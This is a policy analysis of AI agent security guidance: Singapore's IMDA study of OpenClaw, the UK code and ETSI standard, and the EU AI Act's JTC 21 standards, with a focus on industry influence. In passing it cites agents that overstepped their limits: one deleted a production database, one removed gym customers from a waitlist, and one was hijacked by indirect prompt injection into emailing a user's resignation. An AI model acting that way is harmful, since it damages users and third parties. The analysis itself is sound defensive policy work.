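IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, is the most detailed of Singapore's texts. IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, both regulates and promotes the country's digital industry. The study applies IMDA's voluntary January framework for agent governance to OpenClaw. Its advice covers assessing risks before use, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and users' responsibilities.

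IMDA names the organisations whose experience it drew on. Two are public bodies, CSA and the government technology agency GovTech. The companies are Microsoft, Tencent, Grab (ride-hailing and delivery), AIDX (AI testing) and Stability Solutions (development of cryptographic proofs). IMDA doesn't say in the study whether these organisations wrote or approved any of the text, so the study's authorship falls somewhere between independent and mixed.

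The study is more concrete than the Five Eyes guide because it uses evidence from industry. It cites a public database that listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April, over ten of them critical. Koi Security, a subsidiary of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. These companies benefit when people worry about OpenClaw, but readers can check the counts.

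Outgoing traffic shows the practical difference best. Instead of having a person approve it, IMDA recommends sending it through a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and the internet. The proxy can also protect passwords:

1. The agent sends a request that contains a placeholder instead of a real password or access key.
2. The proxy checks whether the organisation's policy allows the agent to contact that service.
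3. It takes the real credential from a secure store, adds it to the request and sends it on.

An attacker who hijacks the agent can't make it reveal a password it never had. The attacker could still misuse any service the proxy allows, so this design would not have stopped the agent that emailed its user's resignation.

The study also describes tests that a small company could run. In one, staff ask the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read and confirm that it fails. In another, they tell it to "clean up the folder" and check that it pauses, shows what it would delete and waits for approval. These tests support the view that companies bring useful knowledge, though IMDA also had an easier job than the six agencies because it was writing about one product.

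The study is strict on some points despite company input. China's emergency team had accepted a virtual machine or container as a way to isolate OpenClaw, but IMDA warns that either may not be enough without further safeguards. It also tells individuals not to use the software for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and tells businesses to keep it out of critical systems and those that handle sensitive data.

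The restriction for businesses applies only to OpenClaw "in its open-source form", and a footnote says critical environments need "enterprise-grade" systems with built-in identity management and policy enforcement. This qualification suits contributors such as Microsoft and Tencent, which sell business software and may gain customers from the advice. The distinction is defensible, because a hobby project with hundreds of known flaws is a poor choice for a hospital. But the footnote presents a commercial product as the remedy, whereas the six agencies suggest that some processes need no agent. IMDA's stated position is "The aim is not to avoid them".

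CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published two weeks later, shortens the study's advice. The study tells people not to install OpenClaw on main devices that hold sensitive data. The advisory limits this warning to the open-source version, which could suggest that a commercial version is safe on such devices. But the advisory is more careful about alternatives. IMDA mentions Nvidia's NemoClaw as an example of a more secure version, while CSA tells organisations to verify for themselves whether NemoClaw and similar products meet their security needs.

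Tencent took part in the study, and its cloud business also helped to write CAICT's guide, which has a clause on users' "direct responsibility". In its section on user responsibility, IMDA instead asks organisations to train staff and explain what the agent can do and when it needs approval. Part of the difference may be that Tencent was a named drafter in China and one of several sources of practical experience in Singapore. But IMDA was also giving advice on free software, so it had less reason to settle what a provider owes its customers.

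## ETSI's AI security standard and the British government code behind it

Singapore's cyber agency asked companies to comment on its guidance but kept control of the text. The British government wrote a code of practice on AI security and then handed it to ETSI, a standards body whose members include many technology companies. The handover is a rough natural experiment on authorship because anyone can compare the government's text with the version ETSI's members produced. ETSI's standard covers AI systems in general and never mentions agents, though several of its provisions apply to them.

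### ETSI and its committee on securing AI

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit body in the south of France and one of the three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises. In a January press release, ETSI (2026) reported over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries, including companies of all sizes, research institutes, universities and governments. The release doesn't give the share of each, but ETSI's competition law guidelines describe it as "an association of public and private companies".

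ETSI's committee on securing AI first met in December 2023, when it took over the programme of an earlier ETSI group (Cadzow, *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, 2025). ETSI's flyer *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the participants as network operators, technology manufacturers, end users, and governments and regulators. The press release for the first version of the standard (ETSI, 2025) mentions international organisations, government bodies and cybersecurity experts but no companies, which makes the committee sound more governmental than it is.

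The standard credits the committee as a whole and names no member company or individual author, so outsiders can't tell which employer's staff wrote a given clause. The committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, works for a consultancy that bears his name, not for an AI company.

### How a text becomes a European Standard

ETSI published the text first as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. The committee that writes a technical specification can approve it. A European Standard also needs the approval of national standards bodies, which in this case went roughly as follows:

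1. In September 2025 ETSI sent a draft to the national bodies of more than 30 European countries.
2. Those bodies consulted people at home. Slovenia's public enquiry, for example, ran until 30 November.
3. The national bodies voted, and ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December.
4. Each national body had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it.

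Companies can influence the second stage by commenting through their national body, but the votes belong to countries.

Following EN 304 223 brings no presumption of complying with the EU AI Act, because it is a European Standard but not a harmonised one. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for it, and Cadzow told a workshop in May 2025 that the Commission had not invited ETSI to work on its standardisation request for the Act. ETSI nevertheless promises "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act" in *A world first* (2026). It has published a comparison between its requirements and the Act, which may save companies work but does not make the standard proof of compliance.

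### Three versions with the same 72 provisions

In May 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code and asked for comments. The final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), came out on 31 January 2025. The government had planned from the start to take the code to a standards body. It chose ETSI because "it enables industry to have a key role", as the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains, and because ETSI's standards are free and usually produced quickly. ETSI announced the first version of its standard on 23 April 2025, less than three months after the Code appeared.

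The table counts each numbered provision once, under its strongest verb, so a provision that contains both "shall" and "should" counts as a "shall". It excludes unnumbered explanatory paragraphs.

| Version | Date | Provisions | Shall | Should | Could |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft | May 2024 | 73 | 43 | 29 | 1 |
| UK Code | January 2025 | 72 | 49 | 23 | 0 |
| TS 104 223 | April 2025 | 72 | 49 | 23 | 0 |
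| EN 304 223 | December 2025 | 72 | 49 | 23 | 0 |

The totals could hide changes that cancel out, but here they don't. Provision by provision, ETSI kept every "shall" and every "should" from the Code, and it moved no duty from one party to another. It made only small edits:

- One provision lets developers share a log of changes with users. ETSI replaced its "may" with "can", because standards bodies use "can" for something that is possible. The Code had defined "may" in that sense, so the meaning stayed the same.
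- A sentence telling organisations to consider testing before deployment became a note, and notes in standards normally explain rather than recommend. Little was lost, since another provision already requires such tests.
- The definition of a system operator, which roughly corresponds to a deployer, now also covers whoever maintains the system. This makes the standard slightly broader.
- ETSI left out a table of examples. One row had said that companies that only resell other people's models were probably out of scope.

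A small mistake also suggests that nobody reworked the provisions closely. ETSI (2025) added two cross-references to the first version, and they appear to be swapped. One points readers to the clause on supply chains for details on securing data, and the other to the clause on infrastructure for provisions on open-source software. Similar references appear in the UK's draft of May 2024 but not in the final Code, so the committee may have worked partly from an older copy. Both incorrect references are still in the December version, although the committee and more than 30 national bodies had a chance to catch them.

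### What changed before ETSI had the text

The larger changes came during the British consultation and can be traced using the draft in the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The department received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Many came from trade or membership bodies, mostly based in the UK and US. The government attributes most of its changes to "feedback" without naming who gave it, so readers can't tell which ones vendors asked for.

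Overall, the Code uses stronger verbs than the draft. In the draft, operators "should" log all inputs and outputs, but in the Code they "shall" log system and user actions, which are more useful for investigating an agent. Developers must now publish hashes so that others can check that model components are genuine. The government also added requirements to design systems to withstand attacks and to delete data securely when a system is retired.

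A few requirements became weaker. The draft required operators to be able to restore a system to a known good state, but the Code only recommends it. For an agent like the one that deleted a production database on Replit, being able to restore the system could be the most valuable protection. The government also dropped a recommendation to use red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks on a system. Some respondents had found the testing provisions too detailed, and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

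Duties also shifted between parties. The next table shows how many provisions each party has to act on, based on the wording or, where a provision names nobody, its context. It leaves out the principle on staff training because the draft uses "developers" there for both companies and their employees. A few provisions could go in another row, but not enough to change the pattern.

| Who has to act | UK draft | UK Code and both ETSI versions |
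|---|---|---|
| Developers but not operators | 30 | 20 |
| Operators but not developers | 6 | 12 |
| Both | 25 | 32 |
| Others, such as those who control the data | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 65 | 67 |

Suppose a travel company buys a ready-made booking assistant and puts it on its website. Under the draft, the developer should tell travellers how to use the assistant and where it might fail. The Code instead requires the travel company to tell them, and requires the developer to give the company the information it needs. The duty moved from provider to deployer and was strengthened from "should" to "shall". The change is sensible, because the travel company knows its customers and the developer may not. But it is also narrowing of the third kind, and someone who only counted verbs would record it as an improvement.

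The change makes no difference for many popular agents. A company that develops an agent and also runs it for customers counts as both developer and operator, so it has both sets of duties.

End users also gained a duty. The draft said they were "not expected or required to implement this Code", but the final version drops that sentence and adds them to the parties that "shall" protect sensitive data. The government said in its response that some stakeholders had wanted it to highlight the responsibilities of certain end users. The clause is milder than the "direct responsibility" for consequences that CAICT's guide gives to individuals, but it also covers consumers, who rarely know what an AI system does with their data.

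### Five provisions that matter most for agents

ETSI's text alone could give the impression that its members had negotiated the softer provisions. The comparison with the British versions shows otherwise.

| Provision in ETSI's numbering | UK draft of May 2024 | UK Code and both ETSI versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1.3: controls and cost | Operators "should seek to apply" controls, considering cost and their risk tolerance | Operators "shall apply" controls, with the same considerations |
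| 5.1.4-1: human oversight | Non-AI safeguards around a model's outputs are required, and human oversight is one option | The ability to oversee the system is recommended |
| 5.2.5-2.1: testers | Independent external evaluation is recommended "where possible" | Independent security testers are recommended |
| 5.2.2-4: vulnerability disclosure | A published process is required | A published policy is required |
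| 5.1.2-6: permissions | Only the permissions that the system needs on other systems | The same, and now also for data sources |

The provision on cost favors companies the most. Operators have to apply controls to the risks they find, but they can choose those controls based on factors that include cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". An operator with a high tolerance could decide that having a person approve its customer-service agent's refunds is too expensive and still comply, even though customers, who had no say in that tolerance, could lose money when the agent makes a mistake.

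All organisations weigh costs when they buy security, so forbidding this would be unrealistic. Other provisions, such as those on logs and permissions, also apply whatever the operator's tolerance. But ETSI's members didn't write the phrase. It was in the government's draft, with a weaker verb, before the public consultation began, and the consultation made it stricter.

Human oversight is the clearest example of a requirement that was weakened. The draft required developers and operators to put effective safeguards around a model's outputs "through non-AI components and processes". For an agent, this could have meant an ordinary program that holds every payment above a certain amount, whatever a hijacked agent tells it. Some respondents objected to the burden of the principle that contained this requirement. The government rewrote the principle around human responsibility and replaced the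 requirement with a recommendation on oversight. Technical measures to support oversight are still mandatory, but only where an organisation has chosen to use oversight to control risk.

The change to the provision on testers is harder to judge. The government removed "where possible", which makes the recommendation sound firmer, but it also removed "external". Neither the Code nor the standard defines "independent", so an in-house team that didn't build the system might qualify, even though its testing wouldn't be external.

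A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a security flaw. The requirement to have one is less demanding than its "shall" makes it look, because it costs little to meet and many technology companies already have such a policy. Neither this requirement nor any other provision obliges a company to report its own incidents to an authority.

The rule on permissions is the standard's version of least privilege and the most useful of the five for agents. It would have helped in the Australian case where an assistant changed a gym's booking system, because an assistant booking a class doesn't need permission to remove other customers from the waiting list. The draft also said that the identities an AI system uses should have limited privileges and that fail-safes might be necessary. Both lines were dropped after the consultation, although the main requirement arguably still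 covers the first.

### References to Google, OpenAI and other companies

The December 2025 version of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* lists documents from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia among its references, along with one by the World Economic Forum and IBM. Most of the other references are from public bodies. All the references are "informative", meaning that nobody has to follow them to comply with the standard.

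In the April version, the same 21 outside documents were labelled "normative", meaning they were necessary to apply the standard. Taken literally, this meant that a hospital would have needed a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes how OpenAI manages the risks of its own models, and NeMo-Guardrails, a software toolkit from Nvidia. None of the provisions told anyone to use these documents, so the label was probably a mistake. The company documents lost this status during ETSI's process, but the published versions don't show whether the committee or the national bodies made the correction.

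The company references came from the British draft, which cited all five companies as well as Microsoft and Deloitte, which ETSI left out. DSIT had used a literature review to match existing publications to its principles and show where they overlapped. This was apparently the review it commissioned from Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI. That review found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources.

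A citation therefore shows that a reviewer found similar advice in a company's document. It doesn't show that the company wrote the provision or asked for it, or that its products meet it. How often a source is cited is also a poor guide to its influence. OpenAI's document appears under one of the 13 principles and Cisco's under five, while OWASP's AI Exchange appears under ten, more than any other source. Detecting borrowing would require comparing the wording of each provision with the cited texts. Still, a mention in a European Standard is good publicity for a product like NeMo-Guardrails.

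### Why ETSI's members left the text alone

ETSI did not reduce the number of subjects in the Code, weaken its verbs or lighten developers' duties. This is evidence against the simplest form of the narrowing hypothesis, that vendors on a committee tend to narrow the standards they work on, though it is weaker than it first appears.

One problem is that DSIT had already consulted industry on the Code before it reached ETSI, so the companies on the committee may have had little left to object to. Companies could comment on the draft in 2024, and DSIT tested the revised Code with "close stakeholders within industry and across government" before publishing it. The draft itself was based on guidelines that the British and American cyber agencies had developed with industry experts.

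The Code was also easy for them to accept. It was voluntary, and DSIT had left out many details because it "did not want to make it prescriptive". Some respondents wanted binding requirements immediately, but the government declined. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few gave figures. A committee considering a mandatory text with specific tests and deadlines might behave quite differently.

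The British government also had good reasons to discourage changes. It wanted its Code and the international standard to match, and had promised to update the Code to mirror whatever ETSI produced, so each change would have meant more work for the government. ETSI lists DSIT and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among the standard's key contributors, so they were in a position to defend their text. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that the updated Code would come soon. It will need few changes, since its provisions are practically identical to the standard's.

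Vendor influence may be easier to find in the guidance that accompanies the standard. When respondents asked for more detail, DSIT commissioned an implementation guide from the IT services company Kainos, and officials reviewed each version. The government then submitted the guide to ETSI, which published its own guide as TR 104 128. John Sotiropoulos also worked at Kainos when he co-led OWASP's list of risks for agents. A security team that wants to know what "proportionate protections" means in practice will probably look in the guide, so whoever writes it has some influence over how strictly people apply the standard. This doesn't show that Kainos weakened anything, and the government wrote the document that contains the requirements.

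### How far the standard covers agents

ETSI defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions". Actions appear only in a note, as something that can follow a prediction. An agent fits the definition because it makes decisions before it acts, but the drafters evidently had other systems in mind. ETSI's examples for the implementation guide include a customer chatbot, a fraud detection system and a law firm's research tool. The example closest to an agent is a hospital chatbot that also schedules appointments.

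The introduction mentions prompt injection, but none of the provisions do. The list of attacks that organisations should consider names data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about a model's training data. A more general provision partly makes up for this by requiring systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks" and unexpected inputs. This covers prompt injection but may demand too much, since OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never go away completely.

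The standard has no provisions on how agents choose tools, what they store in long-term memory or how they deal with other agents, and it doesn't require a way to shut a system down quickly. It also has little on failures that don't involve an attacker, partly because the government had ruled requests about safety out of scope. Under the standard, operators should look for unexpected behaviour in their logs, so they might notice an agent that sends messages through calendar invitations.

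The standard's definitions could leave out people who are harmed by an agent they don't use. Developers and operators "should" support end users and "affected entities" after a cyber security incident, but the standard defines affected entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list was directly affected and hadn't used the assistant, so on a literal reading the customer belongs to neither group. The drafters probably meant people who don't use the system directly. ETSI kept the odd wording from the British Code.

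ETSI seems to regard the standard as its starting point for agents. The programme for its security conference in October 2026 lists a talk by the committee's chair, whose title presents EN 304 223 as "setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". It is a reasonable baseline for permissions and logs. The committee's other projects could also help with agents, though they aren't specifically about them:

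- TS 104 216 explains how to assess an AI system against the standard, so an outside tester would have an agreed method to use.
- TS 104 158 is a planned common format for describing AI incidents and scoring how serious they are. Organisations could use it to compare reports, but a format doesn't oblige anyone to report.
- TR 104 159 applies the standard to generative AI. ETSI announced in January that it would focus on deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

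ETSI's work on agents themselves has mostly concerned telecoms. AI Standards Hub lists a 2025 study on using agents for network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones. A May 2026 article in ETSI's magazine covered agents in core networks, the central part of a phone system.

ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, has also begun a security text specifically for agents. *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* is a proposed recommendation due at the end of 2028. Its five supporters are China Telecom, China Unicom, China Mobile, the equipment maker ZTE and ETRI, a South Korean research institute. ETSI's committee is only on the list of groups to keep informed. China Mobile also leads the drafting of China's mandatory standard for agents, so it could help write both a national and an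 international standard.

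## Company seats on the committee writing the EU AI Act's standards

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC writes standards for the EU AI Act. Companies that follow these standards are meant to be presumed to comply with the Act, unlike companies that follow ETSI's standard. In 2025 a campaign group found that more than half of the committee members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies.

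### Why the committee's wording carries so much weight

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in critical infrastructure, education, the workplace and the courts. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that sorts invoices for a small accounting firm probably wouldn't.

The Act sets goals for high-risk systems and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. For example, providers must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, which the Act doesn't define. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), most providers can assess their own systems. A company could therefore help write a standard, apply it to its own agent and declare the agent compliant before anyone outside the company had tested it.

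The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law once the European Commission has cited them. In 2024 it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect yet and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can read a draft when it goes out for public comment, but not the arguments behind it.

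The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. If the standards fall short, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

### From a company's proposal to a European standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, so a company can't join directly. Its proposal takes roughly this route:

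1. The company joins a national standards body, usually for a fee, and that body appoints one of its employees as an expert.
2. Experts draft the text in one of JTC 21's five working groups and settle differences by consensus. At this level they represent themselves and their employers, not their countries.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies vote and send comments, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body.
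4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote again.
5. The Commission assesses the result and decides whether to cite it.

Each country forms its position in its own "mirror committee". A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, but a start-up or a charity rarely can. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied 30 of the 52 listed members in the Netherlands and more than half of the 89 in the United Kingdom, which still takes part after Brexit. Only two of the British members came from civil society.

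The Commission gave the work to CEN and CENELEC and left out ETSI, which companies can join directly. Corporate Europe Observatory says the EU reportedly thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI. Voting by country makes it harder for a company to turn its size into votes, but Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, and the company hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. Heads of delegation have to present the position agreed in their country, not their employer's, but someone who chairs the national discussion has a good chance of influencing that position.

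### The 2025 count

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves as involved, added others whom members had named in posts, and found a few more through conference profiles.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
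| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The first two rows add up to the 55% that the group reported as corporate. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the named categories.

The figures support the claim that industry is the largest group better than they support the report's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, and civil society had roughly as many members. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four members each, and Amazon had two. Most European companies had only one person on the committee, so the largest technology companies did stand out for having more than one.

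The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the group's list covers at most about 70% of them. Self-reporting could have biased the list, although the group saw no reason to think so. Consultants who want clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on LinkedIn, and some companies may prefer that their staff not mention it.

### The reply and a newer survey

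JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded part of the criticism, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups and that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. The Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work. It added that AI had attracted clearly more civil society experts than other safety legislation.

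A newer survey seems to contradict the count. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform that only participants and a few officials can open, and the Commission's summary omits the number of replies and the size of each group.

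Both counts could be accurate. If the survey treated consultants as independents, the comparable share of Corporate Europe Observatory's list would be 62%, which is everyone except the 54 corporate employees. The two sources would then disagree about whom consultants represent, and JTC 21 doesn't require consultants to disclose their clients. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

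Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good objection to copying the rules in full, but publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by pointing to a code of conduct that includes transparency. The same code restricts participants from revealing who else attended or whom those people work for.

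### What a count of seats leaves out

The number of seats a group holds is a poor measure of how much of the standards it writes. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafting in practice and at most five write. If those five work for companies, companies could write the text even on a committee with evenly balanced seats. Civil society could also have more influence than its share of seats, because its few members were very active in the working groups.

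A count also treats people as independent when they may not be. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make much the same point, and all of them turned out to have the same line manager. The expert was anonymous and critical of the process, but a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC had also seen experts from one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries.

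Companies also differ in what they want. DEKRA, which had two people on the list, tests and certifies products and would gain from a requirement for outside testing, which companies that sell AI systems would have to pay for. Counting both kinds of company as "industry" hides a disagreement that could decide whether a standard requires outside testing.

### The dispute over quality management

The best-documented dispute over content concerned quality management, the procedures a provider uses to keep its systems within the rules. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard the Commission has since ruled unsuitable. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor for the European work on quality management.

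The main problem was the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it is risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it is risk to people's health, safety and rights. If an agent that screens job applicants wrongly rejects older people, the company could, under the ISO meaning, weigh the harm to applicants against its own chance of profit and the cost of fixing the agent. Under the Act's meaning, the harm counts regardless of the cost to the company.

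The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and change whatever didn't fit the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. JTC 21's replacement, EN 18286, went to enquiry in October 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026.

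This case gives some support to the narrowing hypothesis, because companies reportedly wanted a text that would have required less of them. But ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, before the Act was final, so nobody wrote it to weaken the Act. A company that already follows an international standard also has a legitimate reason to want the same one in Europe. The attempt failed even though a company employee was the editor. The other experts could object, and the Commission could check the result against a legal text.

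### The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

The standard closest to agent security is prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) records that it went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, and lists it at that stage. Germany's enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

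Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Companies may still be short of time. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimated that companies need at least 12 months to prepare, so the standards would have to be finished by the start of December 2026. Twelve months may be more than companies need, because one of the paper's authors runs a company that tests AI and all the estimates come from people close to industry.

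CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the enquiry draft, takes a provider through the following steps:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the assets that need protection.
2. Identify weaknesses and threats that are specific to AI, and decide which risks matter.
3. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks.
4. Test the system against acceptance criteria.
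5. Document the risks, measures and tests, and write instructions for use.

The draft covers five main dangers: poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, theft of confidential information, and flaws in the model. Its tests include red teaming, which the British government dropped from its code, but no heading mentions an outside tester.

Agents, tools and long-term memory don't appear in the headings either. Agents still fall under the draft's definition of an AI system, which includes systems whose decisions affect "physical or virtual environments". The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that made an agent resign on its user's behalf. ETSI's standard mentions prompt injection only in its introduction, so this draft is more explicit. But it covers the threats particular to generative AI in a single clause of about a page, while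 the five main dangers take up about eleven pages.

Two limits on the draft's scope matter more for agents than the missing word. The draft deals with attacks by malicious third parties, so it wouldn't cover an agent that deletes a database by mistake while carrying out a task. It also leaves out conventional security for the infrastructure around the AI system, and a provider could argue that this exclusion covers least privilege, the most useful protection for many agents. Neither limit is good evidence of company influence. The first comes from the Act's article on cybersecurity, and other standards in the set are supposed to cover human oversight and risks that don't involve an attacker.

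One of the draft's principles lets a provider use another measure if a technique isn't "reasonably attainable" and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary, since nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. But a provider that assesses itself would also be the first to judge that justification. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, so this principle may need tighter wording before the standard is cited. ETSI's provision on cost and "corporate risk tolerance" would probably have been harder to reconcile with that requirement.

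The word "risk" could cause difficulty again. The draft copies the Act's definition, but a note to its separate definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". The note comes from an older international standard on information security. A note has much less force than a requirement, and the draft's introduction does include harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. But a provider that relied on the note might rank an attack that embarrasses the company above one that harms a job applicant.

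In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It hasn't said which of these problems applied to the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, or whether company experts caused them. There is much less public information about disputes over prEN 18282 than about disputes over the quality management standard.

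### Research on companies in standards committees

Much of the research counts participants or measures how quickly committees work, because comparing the content of successive drafts is slow and often impossible for outsiders. Outsiders can compare drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where the China Mobile employees sent theirs, because it keeps its drafts and discussions public.

Timothy Simcoe, an economist, used those records in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) to study why the organisation's standard-setting slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. He estimated companies' involvement in each working group from participants' email addresses. He compared proposed standards with informational documents, which companies have less reason to fight over. Greater company involvement was associated with longer delays for proposed standards relative to informational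 documents. Simcoe attributed the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from a standard.

This is consistent with the argument over quality management that delayed JTC 21 by a year, but delaying a standard doesn't necessarily narrow it. Companies with competing products may hold each other up and still agree on a strict text, and the extra time may let them find mistakes.

A second study of the same organisation, Simcoe and David Waguespack's *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), suggests that an author's identity stops mattering once a proposal receives closer scrutiny. On busy days, the task force's emails announcing new drafts happened to replace some authors' names with "et al.", so readers didn't see who had written a draft. The researchers compared the effect of hiding prominent names with that of hiding obscure ones. Names explained up to three-quarters of the gap in publication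 between prominent and obscure authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a first screening and were examined more closely.

The finding is useful for JTC 21 because it suggests that close reading can remove an advantage that comes from reputation, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of having enough staff to write the first draft. The comparison is also imperfect, because being prominent is different from working for a large company, and internet protocols seldom raise questions about people's rights.

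Small companies may also lose from unequal participation. Kilian and colleagues list unequal influence in the committees and the annual cost of complying among the problems for AI providers, and warn that the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. A requirement that is expensive for everyone can help a large company, which can afford it more easily than its rivals. Companies may therefore not always want weaker requirements. A dominant company might accept a strict standard if its smaller competitors couldn't meet it.

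### Funded seats and other remedies

To try to correct the imbalance, the EU pays for four organisations to take part. They are called Annex III organisations, after the part of the EU law that describes them. The amounts below are yearly averages for all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
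| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These organisations can see working documents, send experts to working groups and comment on drafts. They have no vote, but they can submit a formal opinion that every voter sees while the ballot is open, a right other experts lack (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). Other groups can take part as partners or liaisons, and adamleonsmith counts 17 of them in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

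The funding has clearly enabled participation. Small Business Standards, one of the funded organisations, leads the group that wrote the quality management standard, for which large companies reportedly wanted the international text. Its role as chair may have helped the critics, though nobody has shown that another chair would have changed the outcome. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but they are judging their own work. Confirming this would require matching their comments with changes in the drafts, which the confidentiality rules prevent.

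The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding mostly covers what these organisations spend on taking part, but people inside the process say it is often too little. Both may be right, because a grant can cover the meetings an organisation attends and still be too small for it to attend them all. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones, but the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join the international committees. Even if they had that right, they would need about twice the staff to take part in both. One non-profit expert also waited nine months for access to JTC 21's documents.

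Greater openness would cost less. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies. She was still asking for more when her inquiry ended in November, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A list of experts with their employers and, for consultants, their clients would settle most of the argument over the two counts.

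The legal scholars Yeung and Shaw would go further. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports their proposal that the Commission should take charge of politically contested standards by writing common specifications. Companies could still comment but would no longer be authors. The Commission would have to take on drafting that it now leaves to others. It used about a dozen officials to review the drafts in February 2025, and writing a security standard from scratch would take far more people who know how AI systems fail.

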